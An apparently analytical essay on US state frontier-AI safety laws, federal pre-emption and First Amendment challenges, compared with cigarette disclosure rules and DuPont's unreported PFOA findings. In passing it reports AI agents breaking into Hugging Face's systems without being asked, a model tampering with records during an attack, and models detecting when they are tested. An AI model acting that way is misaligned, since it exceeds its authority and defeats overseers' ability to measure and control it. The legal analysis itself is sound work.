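Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, but it does not require the frameworks and audits until January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

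Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The lead auditor signs the report, and within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

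This is the only provision in the three state laws under which an outsider examines a company's files before anything has gone wrong. An auditor reading internal test results might notice, for example, that the company had left an alarming result out of its transparency report.

However, the company chooses and pays the auditor. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which would make it hard for the auditor to support a finding the company disputes. The auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework, so a company that promised little can pass easily.

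Oddly, the audit also covers only Section 10 of the act, while the duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. An auditor would have some reason to look at incidents, since a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. But the act does not require anyone to check whether a company reported every incident it should have.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
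|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Who receives it | Cal OES | DFS office | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
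| Explicit power to consider new reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. New York's first anonymised summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### A shorter deadline for the same four incidents

New York and Illinois use California's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception by the model. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore go unreported in all three states. The 72-hour deadline would not change this, because it only speeds up reports that companies must already file.

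Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 five days before the Hugging Face break-in began, so neither law could respond to it. But New York's legislature had already passed a broader bill in 2025. That bill defined a "safety incident" to include a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of model weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. Such an event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

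OpenAI's agents acted without being asked, and the company's controls failed. OpenAI could have disputed the evidence of increased risk, but having called the attack a warning shot, it would not have been very convincing. The 2025 text was originally due to take effect ninety days after signing, so it would have applied by the end of March 2026, before the first agent left its note on the shared service.

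The old definition also had faults. An agent that books the wrong flight has done something its user didn't request, so only the phrase about increased risk would have excluded trivial incidents, and companies would have judged for themselves which incidents met it. But its risk threshold was lower than "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it did not require deception.

New York's final law is also limited to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company could argue that the law does not cover a research model it built and tested in California and never released. That argument would be weaker if any of the company's engineers worked on the model in New York.

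### Could New York close the gap by regulation?

The new DFS office can adopt rules to implement the act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would serve safety and transparency. Illinois and California did not similarly invite their agencies to consider more requirements.

DFS could try to use this power in two ways. It could keep the definition and write a rule explaining when deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, for instance whenever a model tampers with its records while attacking someone else's computers. Or it could create a separate duty to report certain events, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission, without calling them critical safety incidents. A company that ignored the new duty would arguably be failing to send a document the act requires, and so could be fined.

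A company would have good arguments against a rule that added new kinds of incident. The act's examples of additional requirements are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. None of these adds a new kind of incident. The legislature also passed a wider definition and then repealed it, which suggests that it considered and rejected the idea.

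New York's highest court has counted that sort of history against an agency. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down indoor smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to pass their own, holding that the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. DFS has a firmer legal basis than the council did, because the act expressly mentions additional reporting and says its list of examples is not complete. A court would probably uphold a narrow rule based on plain facts but strike down one that restored the 2025 definition.

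DFS does not appear to have proposed a rule yet. An amendment by the legislature would be safer. The office's annual report may recommend one, but the first isn't due until January 2028.

### The federal government against the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate state AI laws the administration considered burdensome. It directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge them in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and it put some states' broadband funding at risk.

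An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. Federal law overrides state law, a principle called pre-emption, only when Congress has passed a statute or an agency has made a rule under powers Congress gave it. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, and its authority over companies that train AI models is doubtful.

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, and its known interventions concern other subjects. In August 2026 it supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). An administration proposal in July singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over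 ideology*). The department formed another AI task force in November, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement.

Without a federal statute to rely on, the department might argue in a suit against the frontier laws that the states are burdening interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

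Congress could settle the matter, and several members have tried. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

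By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a tougher bill that would override state laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This draft and the earlier proposal were among dozens of AI proposals in Congress that month (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Neither appears to have become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

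The best argument for pre-emption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state sets national policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Dougherty (2026) reports Illinois lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market, and describes their laws as a state-driven national standard. Levi and colleagues call the laws an emerging patchwork.

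The three laws use the same definitions, so "patchwork" is a strong word for them. DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audits. All three also let a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one. The states' best reply is therefore that their laws already allow for a national rule, but Congress has not passed one.

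The public might be better off with the Senate draft than with these state laws, which don't let any state block a dangerous model. But a power to block releases might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. If Congress overrides the state laws without requiring developers to report incidents and internal risk assessments, officials will know less about such models than they do now.

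### Can a state make a company describe its own dangers?

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have it too. Courts still let governments require many disclosures, such as ingredient lists. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state may make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. When a law compels a company to express an opinion outside a commercial setting, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive.

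*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most useful precedent for a company challenging SB 53. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found those requirements probably unconstitutional. The state argued that it only wanted transparency, but the judges said the law forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

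A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had considered a law that made online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful content. It found that this requirement probably also violated the First Amendment, because it made businesses give the state their opinions about speech. But the judges suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, which helps the states defend their AI laws.

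xAI is now testing how the line applies to AI developers. It sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes them publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company makes two main claims: that the law compels speech, and that it takes trade secrets without compensation, an argument cigarette makers have also used against disclosure.

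In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. He also rejected xAI's request for strict scrutiny, treating the summaries as commercial speech, which gets an intermediate level of protection. However, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A company normally needs to show that it is likely to prevail to get such an order.

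xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled. Lawfare notes that the appeal may address how courts should evaluate such disclosure requirements as compelled speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, took California's side on this point. Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The institute usually defends speakers against the government, so its support carries some weight.

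A state can more easily defend requiring a training-data summary than a frontier AI framework, because the summary reports facts, such as whether a dataset contains copyrighted books, while the framework requires predictions on which serious researchers disagree, such as whether a model could contribute to fifty deaths. A developer who thinks such fears are overblown could argue that the framework forces it to discuss its product in terms legislators chose, as the social media law did. The developer would probably start with the risk that a model helps people with weapons, because that danger lies in the information the model gives them.

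The states' best answer is that the company decides what to say. It can write that it tested a model and found no catastrophic risk, as long as that is not misleading. The framework describes how the company runs its own business. The dangers it covers are weapons, cyberattacks and out-of-control models, which are much less like political opinions than the definition of hate speech is. This seems the stronger argument, but *X Corp.* makes its success far from certain in California. That precedent does not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. In 2009, the appeals court that covers New York upheld a rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts.

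The duties are not equally exposed:

- The published risk assessments look most vulnerable, together with the justification a company must publish when it changes its framework, since both ask for judgments.
- The confidential summaries of internal risk assessments ask for judgments too, but the company need not present them to the public as its own message. That helps the state somewhat, though *NetChoice* also involved reports to the government.
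- The release date, supported languages and other basic items in a transparency report are plain facts about a product.
- Incident reports should also be fairly safe, because they record events. Their weak point is the requirement to explain why an incident qualifies, which for a deceptive model means stating that it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a court struck down New York's requirement to publish assessments, the incident reporting requirement could survive, because under the act its remaining parts would stay in force. A duty to report that a model had entered someone else's systems without permission would be even easier to defend, since the company would only have to state what happened.

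## Cigarette disclosure laws before and after the lawsuits

xAI's claim that a disclosure law takes its trade secrets has worked before. In 2002 cigarette makers used it to defeat a Massachusetts law on ingredients, one of four disclosure rules they have faced since the 1960s. Smokers and states were suing the same companies for much of that time, so it is possible to compare what the rules brought out with what discovery did.

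| Rule | What companies disclosed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission guidance, 1966–2008 | Tar and nicotine figures for each brand | Everyone |
| Comprehensive Smoking Education Act, 1984 | Names of additives, without companies, brands or amounts | The federal health department, and congressional committees that asked |
| Massachusetts law, 1996 | Ingredients of each brand, by relative amount | Nobody: the state never enforced it |
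| Section 904 of the Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Internal documents on health effects, among other things | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

### A list of additives with no brands on it

The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984) was to make Americans more aware of the health effects of smoking, but its section on additives did little to serve that purpose. That section, in the U.S. Code as *List of cigarette ingredients*, required every company that made, packaged or imported cigarettes to send the health department a yearly list of what it added to the tobacco. The list did not identify the company or the brand, and companies could file jointly through one representative. The first lists were due in April 1986, according to HHS's *Notice Regarding Requirement for Submission of List of Ingredients Added to Tobacco* (1985).

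The department could report to Congress on research into additives and name any ingredient that it thought posed a health risk. The section gave it no power to ban an additive or to ask how much of it a cigarette contained. Officials had to treat the lists as trade secrets, store them in a locked cabinet and record who read them. A congressional committee could obtain a list on request, but the department then had to notify whoever had filed it.

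A government toxicologist could therefore learn that a company was adding ammonia to a cigarette, but not which company or which cigarette, and so could not work out what any smoker inhaled. California's yearly summary of AI incidents will also omit names, but Cal OES receives the full report and removes the names itself, whereas the health department never had them.

The lists stayed secret for eight years, until the industry published the names of 599 additives on April 13, 1994. The Roanoke Times' *Cigarette Additives Disclosed* (1994) attributed this to pressure from Congress, which was to question company executives at a hearing the next day. Philip Morris said in an advertisement in the Winston-Salem Chronicle (1994) that May that it wanted to set the record straight because the list's legal confidentiality "has been violated". Both explanations may be true, but under either one, the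 list came out for reasons other than the 1984 act working as its drafters intended.

The industry said independent experts had found the additives safe in the quantities used, according to The Independent's *Tobacco firms publish cherished secrets*. Henry Waxman, the California congressman investigating the industry, replied that he wouldn't trust those experts. Readers could not check the industry's claim because the list of additives gave no quantities.

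The list also didn't include the additives' purposes. Ammonia was on it, but the public learned why that mattered only through a leak. In October 1995, eighteen months after the list became public, *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995) described two confidential Brown & Williamson reports. According to these reports, most of the leading companies added ammonia compounds, which enhanced the delivery of nicotine to smokers. The industry vehemently denied trying to keep smokers hooked by raising nicotine levels.

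### How an accurate tar figure misled smokers

Tar and nicotine figures had the opposite problem. They were public, specific to each brand and mostly accurate, and they still misled people.

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its ban on advertising cigarettes' tar and nicotine figures, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*. A company could publish the figures if it had tested its cigarettes by a standard procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method, and made no claim about reduced health risks. Publication was optional at first. In 1970, facing a rule that would have required it, the main companies agreed to put the figures in their advertisements.

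The figures went wrong in four steps:

1. A machine smokes the cigarette. It takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until it reaches a set butt length, and a filter pad catches the tar and nicotine for weighing and analysis.
2. The manufacturer makes tiny holes in the cigarette's filter. Each puff now draws in fresh air through the holes as well as smoke through the tobacco, so the pad catches less and the reading falls.
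3. A person smokes the same cigarette. Someone addicted to nicotine wants a certain dose of it, so they take bigger or more frequent puffs, often without noticing. Their lips or fingers may also cover some of the holes, which the machine leaves open.
4. The tar comes with the nicotine. The smoker of a "light" cigarette can take in about as much of both as before, although the advertised figures are much lower.

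Step 3 is called compensation. In 2008 the FTC named it as the main reason smokers could learn nothing meaningful from the readings about what they inhaled, even when comparing brands. It added that manufacturers had changed cigarette designs over the years in ways that made compensation easier.

People inside the companies had noticed a problem decades earlier. In the federal racketeering case, Judge Kessler found that the companies had long known that low-tar cigarettes offered no clear health benefit and had marketed them as less harmful anyway. SourceWatch's *Cambridge filter method* also lists a March 1974 Philip Morris memorandum titled "Moral Issue on FTC Tar", though a title alone is weak evidence.

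The National Cancer Institute's Monograph 13, a 2001 review of the science, found no convincing evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. It also found that many smokers had switched to low-tar brands because they were worried about their health. Some of them might otherwise have quit, in which case publishing the tar figures did more harm than publishing nothing would have.

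The FTC took another seven years to withdraw its guidance. It proposed the withdrawal in July 2008 and made it final that autumn. Under the proposal, advertisers should also stop using phrases such as "per FTC Method" (FTC, 2008). *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* described the withdrawal as removing the commission's "apparent imprimatur" from cigarette advertisements, and noted that the commission had long asked for a better test. Meanwhile, in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), Philip Morris's parent company argued before the Supreme Court that the commission's tolerance of the figures should block a suit by smokers of "light" cigarettes. The court rejected this argument by five votes to four.

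AI developers' test results are open to a similar objection. A dangerous-capability test measures a model under conditions that the model's users may not reproduce, and Bommasani and colleagues noted that models can often detect testing. A developer could truthfully report a score while knowing that the test understated the danger. The score might still count as a misleading statement under SB 53, but the Attorney General would need something like the 1974 memorandum to prove what the developer knew.

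### Massachusetts asks for the recipes

In 1996 Massachusetts tried to fix the main defect of the federal lists. According to the opinion in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, manufacturers would have to list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount, except for tobacco, water and reconstituted tobacco sheet. The state's health department could publish the lists whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health".

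The companies sued at once. They argued that the federal system of anonymous lists left no room for a stricter state law. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Harshbarger* (1997) records that the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, rejected that argument in 1997. The companies also argued that the state law would take their property without compensation. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensating the owner. A trade secret is a kind of property, and publishing it destroys its value because competitors can then copy the recipe.

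The government can sometimes disclose a company's secrets without paying compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency do this with some data from pesticide makers. The companies had submitted the data knowing the agency might disclose it, and had received a valuable licence to sell pesticides in exchange.

Massachusetts could hope for the same treatment, and in 2001 a panel of the First Circuit upheld its law. According to Tobacco Control Laws, the panel thought the lists would help consumers learn whether their brand contained harmful additives, and saw no less burdensome way to inform them. But the court reheard the case and struck the law down on December 2, 2002. It reasoned that the state's health goal might be compelling, but the law was not tailored closely enough to it, and losing their secrets would harm the companies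 far more than disclosure would benefit the public (Tobacco Control Laws, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, 2002). Unlike the pesticide makers, the cigarette companies also got no substantial benefit in return, because they could already sell their product legally.

The court's objection about tailoring was reasonable, since a health department can warn people about one additive without publishing a whole recipe. Its objection that the benefits were speculative is less convincing, because the state could hardly show what the ingredient lists would reveal before it had seen them. When the panel ruled in 2001, Attorney General Tom Reilly said that very little was known about the health effects of additives, according to Convenience Store News' *Courts Back Tobacco Disclosure Law*.

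The decision is also a weak precedent. The three judges split three ways (Holland & Knight, 2004), so the outcome is clearer than the rule behind it. xAI also faces a difficulty that the cigarette makers did not, because Judge Bernal found that it had described its secrets too generally, whereas a recipe for Marlboro is plainly a secret. SB 53 mostly avoids the issue by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but those redactions may also remove information about a model's dangers.

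### Section 904: original documents without a lawsuit

In June 2009, eleven years after the tobacco settlements, Congress passed a much more ambitious law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which put the FDA in charge of regulating tobacco products. Section 904 requires companies to give the agency the ingredients of each brand and their quantities, which is roughly what Massachusetts had wanted. Companies must also report the amounts of harmful substances in each product and its smoke.

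Section 904(a)(4) is unusual because it requires companies to hand over all documents developed after June 22, 2009 that relate to the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their products. They must do this even if the FDA has not asked for the documents and nobody has sued.

The FDA's *Health Document Submission Requirements for Tobacco Products (Revised)* (2023) interprets the duty broadly. Its definition of "document" comes from Rule 34, the federal court rule on producing documents in discovery, and includes emails, laboratory notes and separately saved drafts. Companies should send unredacted copies, and each submission should include an index listing every document's author, recipients and custodian (the person who holds it). Minnesota's lawyers had to go to court repeatedly to get similar indexes.

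The duty also covers "future" products, which the FDA interprets to include experimental products at any stage of research. The AI Act leaves unclear whether it covers unreleased models. A tobacco company that withholds documents risks a court injunction or seizure of its products, a more serious threat than a $1 million fine.

In practice, the FDA currently enforces the duty to submit documents only for those developed between June 23 and December 31, 2009, so a company founded in 2015 would normally have nothing to submit. Companies must submit documents from that period at least 90 days before putting a product on the market, and must preserve later ones in case the agency asks for them.

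Six health groups objected in a June 2013 comment published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013). They pointed out that the statute requires companies to hand over documents continuously and that the FDA had collected six months' worth in four years. The agency has not changed its position since. In a September 2025 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), it proposes to keep the same window and expects about ten companies to make 32 submissions a year.

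The notice gives no reason for the limit, but the volume of documents is a likely one. Lawyers preparing for trial will read millions of pages to find the few that matter, as Minnesota's did, but a regulator that receives every health-related email from a whole industry, with no specific question to answer, may reasonably doubt that anybody will read them.

### Menthol and JUUL

Section 904(b) lets the FDA make narrower requests, for existing documents on particular subjects. This is effectively an investigative demand, although it does not extend to testimony. The FDA appears to have used this power to seek documents from before the act, although the health groups wrote in 2013 that it did not seem to have done so. The FDA's *Information Request Regarding Menthol in Cigarettes*, from 2010, set out a demand to about 116 manufacturers that included marketing documents going back to January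 1990. The request covered, among other things, how companies aimed menthol brands at particular demographic groups and at people who had never used tobacco.

An advisory committee had a year to write a report on menthol and needed the answers for it. The FDA posted some of the companies' written submissions online. In one, R.J. Reynolds explained that some non-menthol cigarettes contain a trace of menthol to "brighten the tobacco flavor". The committee discussed confidential material in closed meetings. It wrote in its report that there were too many internal industry documents to review systematically, so FDA consultants had read a selection (Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, 2011). It was these internal documents that helped the committee understand how companies had marketed menthol to children, adolescents and ethnic minorities.

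Even a broad demand for documents can let a company leave out useful evidence. On April 24, 2018, the FDA ordered JUUL Labs, whose e-cigarettes had become popular in schools, to produce documents by June 19 on its marketing, its products' design and effects on young people, and complaints. The agency required unredacted documents and the underlying data, but only final versions (FDA, 2018). This limit reduced duplication, but it also excluded earlier drafts that might have shown investigators what had been removed.

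By October JUUL said it had given the FDA more than 50,000 pages that "support our public statements" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). An investigator mainly needs the pages that contradict those statements. The FDA had just inspected JUUL's headquarters and collected over 1,000 pages of marketing records (National Law Review).

In July 2019 a House subcommittee held hearings on JUUL, for which it had requested documents from the company. Afterwards, the FDA told JUUL's chief executive that the company seemed to have given the subcommittee more than it gave the FDA, although the requests were substantially similar (FDA, 2019). The FDA asked for everything JUUL had sent or would send to Congress. Without the subcommittee's requests, it might not have known that anything was missing. The EU's AI Office will have the same difficulty when it requests information from a developer, unless a whistleblower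 or another authority gives it something to compare the answer with.

Lawsuits by the states then produced far more. The archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds 4.9 million JUUL documents, including emails, investor reports and focus-group studies of flavours, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*. The comparison with 50,000 pages is rough, since JUUL kept sending papers to the FDA after 2018. Anyone can read the archive, but federal law forbids the FDA to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains under section 904. The FDA can give that information to Congress and the courts. People can request the rest under freedom-of-information law, but the agency does not appear to have published any general collection of the health documents it has received.

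### One set of experiments, reported three ways

Philip Morris's research on additives shows that a regulator loses information when it receives a number or a summary without the documents behind it. In Project MIX, the company tested combinations of 333 additives. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) compared the published results with internal company papers that litigation had made public.

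The published summary was reassuring. Four journal articles concluded that there was no evidence of substantial toxicity from the additives.

The numbers in those articles were harder to interpret. The company reported toxins as a proportion of the total particulate matter (all the tiny particles) in the smoke, but the additives increased the particulate matter too. If additives raise both the particulate matter and a toxin by 20 per cent, the reported ratio stays the same even though the smoker gets 20 per cent more of the toxin from each cigarette.

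The internal documents showed that the company's scientists changed their method of analysis after their first statistical results had indicated that additives made the smoke more toxic. Wertz and colleagues also noted that the animal experiments used so few rats that they could easily have missed a real effect. Wertz's coauthor Stanton Glantz is a longstanding opponent of the industry, and there can be honest reasons for changing an analysis in this way. But readers who know that the change followed an unfavorable result will want to know what those reasons were.

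An AI developer could do much the same. Suppose a model scores alarmingly high on a test of whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The team decides, perhaps rightly, that the test was badly designed, changes it and gets a lower score. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment, but the summary could describe the second test accurately without mentioning the first. An Illinois auditor or the AI Office could ask for the original results, if the company still had them.

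The least demanding part of section 904 would help here. It requires cigarette companies to preserve their health documents even though the FDA is not collecting them, and makes losing them a violation. SB 53 has no such rule for test results. Adding one would cost AI companies very little, because they already store enormous quantities of data, and would not require them to publish trade secrets.

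## DuPont's unreported findings on PFOA

Chemical companies have had to report alarming findings to the US government since January 1, 1977, when the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect, while cigarette makers had no general duty to hand over their health research until 2009. In 1981 DuPont, one of the largest chemical companies, learned that an industrial chemical called PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, but did not tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency found out twenty years later from a lawyer who was suing the company.

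### A duty that begins with information

Section 8(e) of the act requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company is exempt only if it knows that EPA already has the information. Before the act, manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, for instance that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016, *Toxic Substances*).

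Unlike most of California's incident reporting, the duty applies before anybody is ill. A bad result in rats can be enough.

The difficulty is deciding when evidence "reasonably supports" a conclusion. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that supporting evidence usually comes before the conclusion, so a company should not wait for proof. The company should weigh how serious an effect is against how likely it is. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure the company needs. Cancer and birth defects in animals are serious enough that a company should presume exposure. Findings about a chemical still in research and development count too, even if the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

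That is a low threshold, but the company's own staff decide whether a finding meets it, and EPA doesn't see the findings they decide not to report. By 1991 the agency had noticed that some companies were weighing a worrying study against everything else they knew and concluding that there was no real risk. Scientists reasonably do this to judge whether a chemical is dangerous. But Section 8(e) requires companies to decide first whether the government should hear about a possible danger, and a company that would rather not report can easily confuse the two questions.

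### The blood tests of 1981

DuPont had used PFOA for Teflon products since 1951 at Washington Works, a plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia. EPA estimated in 2005 that the body takes more than four years to get rid of half the PFOA in it.

In 1981, 3M, DuPont's supplier, warned the company that PFOA might cause birth defects in laboratory rats, because some rat pups seemed to have damaged eye lenses. This comes from *EPA Says DuPont Violated Reporting Rules*, a summary of the EPA's allegations in the trade publication FloorDaily. The same year, DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at the plant and learned that at least one of them had passed the chemical to her fetus.

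The Environmental Working Group (EWG), a campaign organisation, gave more detail when it accused DuPont of breaking the law. According to EWG (2003), DuPont found the chemical in one baby's umbilical cord blood and in another baby's blood, and recorded serious birth defects in two of seven babies whose mothers its medical staff had monitored.

Seven births are far too few to show that PFOA caused the defects, and EPA based its later charge on the blood results alone. But a warning about rat pups, followed by evidence that the chemical reaches human fetuses, seems to be the kind of information section 8(e) was meant to cover. DuPont answered that it had already given EPA similar animal data, and that the human results merely confirmed those data and were not conclusive. EPA replied that it had never had any human data on this point. EPA's argument is stronger, because the law doesn't require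 conclusive results and people may not respond as rats do.

### An amnesty for overdue reports

During the 1980s EPA brought occasional cases under section 8(e). It pursued Union Carbide in 1984, Monsanto in 1989 and Halocarbon Products in 1990, each over a single study or piece of information. By then the agency suspected that companies had many more unreported studies, and companies complained that the very high penalties discouraged them from looking. In February 1991 EPA offered them a deal called the Compliance Audit Program:

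- The company searches its own files and submits every study it should have reported.
- It pays $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other.
- It pays no more than $1 million in total, however many studies it finds.
- EPA seeks no further penalty for reporting those studies late.
- A company official certifies that the final report is true, accurate and complete.

EPA warned companies that did not participate to expect active enforcement. In a later notice, EPA (1991) urged participants to send studies as they found them, and said it would look unfavourably on requests for more time from a company that had sent nothing.

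By 1996 EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its 2026 filing *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The companies submitted thousands of overdue reports, and several, including DuPont, paid the maximum of $1 million. DuPont's final report, in October 1992, listed 1,380 studies, of which 24 concerned human health. At the standard rates it would have owed $8,427,000. The cap reduced this to $1 million, or about $725 a study.

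These numbers suggest that compliance before 1991 was poor. The law had been in force for fourteen years, and occasional oversights can't explain how a company came to have more than a thousand overdue studies. The total probably overstates the number of real dangers, though. EPA worried that companies would send too much, and once a company had reached the cap, it could add doubtful studies at no extra cost and gain protection from later penalties.

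DuPont still left out the blood tests. EPA did not have them until 2001, so they cannot have been among the 1,380. Under the audit, as under section 8(e), each company decided which of its own studies were reportable.

### The water tests, and a promise EPA came to regret

DuPont also knew that PFOA was getting into drinking water. EWG dates the first finding in a public supply to 1984, at Little Hocking, Ohio. EPA (2013) has posted the fullest account of what followed, a case file that includes the agency's settlement memorandum and a judge's order setting out both sides' arguments.

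According to EPA, DuPont set a guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in drinking water in early June 1991, though DuPont says this was provisional until the following February. On June 23 it detected PFOA in a new well at Lubeck, West Virginia, less than three miles from the plant. Three days later it began reviewing its water results since 1984 to decide whether it had to report them. One sample had contained 3.9 parts per billion, almost four times the guideline, but DuPont decided that no report was necessary.

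EPA had made that decision easier to defend. On June 20, less than a week before the review began, it had suspended the part of its guidance that covered widespread environmental contamination, which it thought companies might misread. It told companies to use their own reasonable judgment about what the statute required. EPA expected to publish new guidance in spring 1992 but did not do so until June 2003.

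In 1996 EPA also told companies in the audit programme that they no longer had to search their files for contamination data, and that data which "predates" the new guidance would not lead to a penalty. When EPA later accused DuPont of hiding the water results, DuPont cited this promise. EPA replied that the promise did not cover 1991 to 1996. The administrative law judge, Barbara Gunning, refused to dismiss the charge but said she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the document, which EPA had drafted and whose interpretation it had changed more than once during the case.

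### What discovery turned up

In May 1997, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont replied a month later but left out the blood tests. The request was direct and had legal force, but it failed because nobody at the agency knew what was missing from the answer. The FDA had the same problem with JUUL two decades later.

Robert Bilott, a lawyer at Taft, Stettinius & Hollister, obtained the papers through discovery in a lawsuit against DuPont. He had first sued the company on behalf of Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill. According to EPA's documents, though, the papers came from a class action over residents' drinking water. Bilott sent copies to the agency on March 6, 2001.

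Discovery brought out documents that section 8(e) had not, partly because it uses a different test. Under section 8(e), DuPont could withhold a document if its staff thought the contents did not reasonably support a conclusion of substantial risk. In a lawsuit, whether a company must hand over a document depends mainly on whether it is relevant to the case, and a judge decides if the two sides disagree.

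More than three years passed before EPA acted on what Bilott had sent. In an announcement dated July 8, 2004, the agency accused DuPont of failing to report the blood tests and the water contamination, and of withholding the blood tests again in 1997 (EPA, 2004). EWG had petitioned EPA in April 2003 to investigate, and EWG's *EPA Finds DuPont Guilty of Withholding Teflon Blood and Water Pollution Studies* presents the case as a response to that petition. EPA's announcement mentions the attorney but not the petition. EWG's title also overstates the outcome, because EPA had only filed a complaint.

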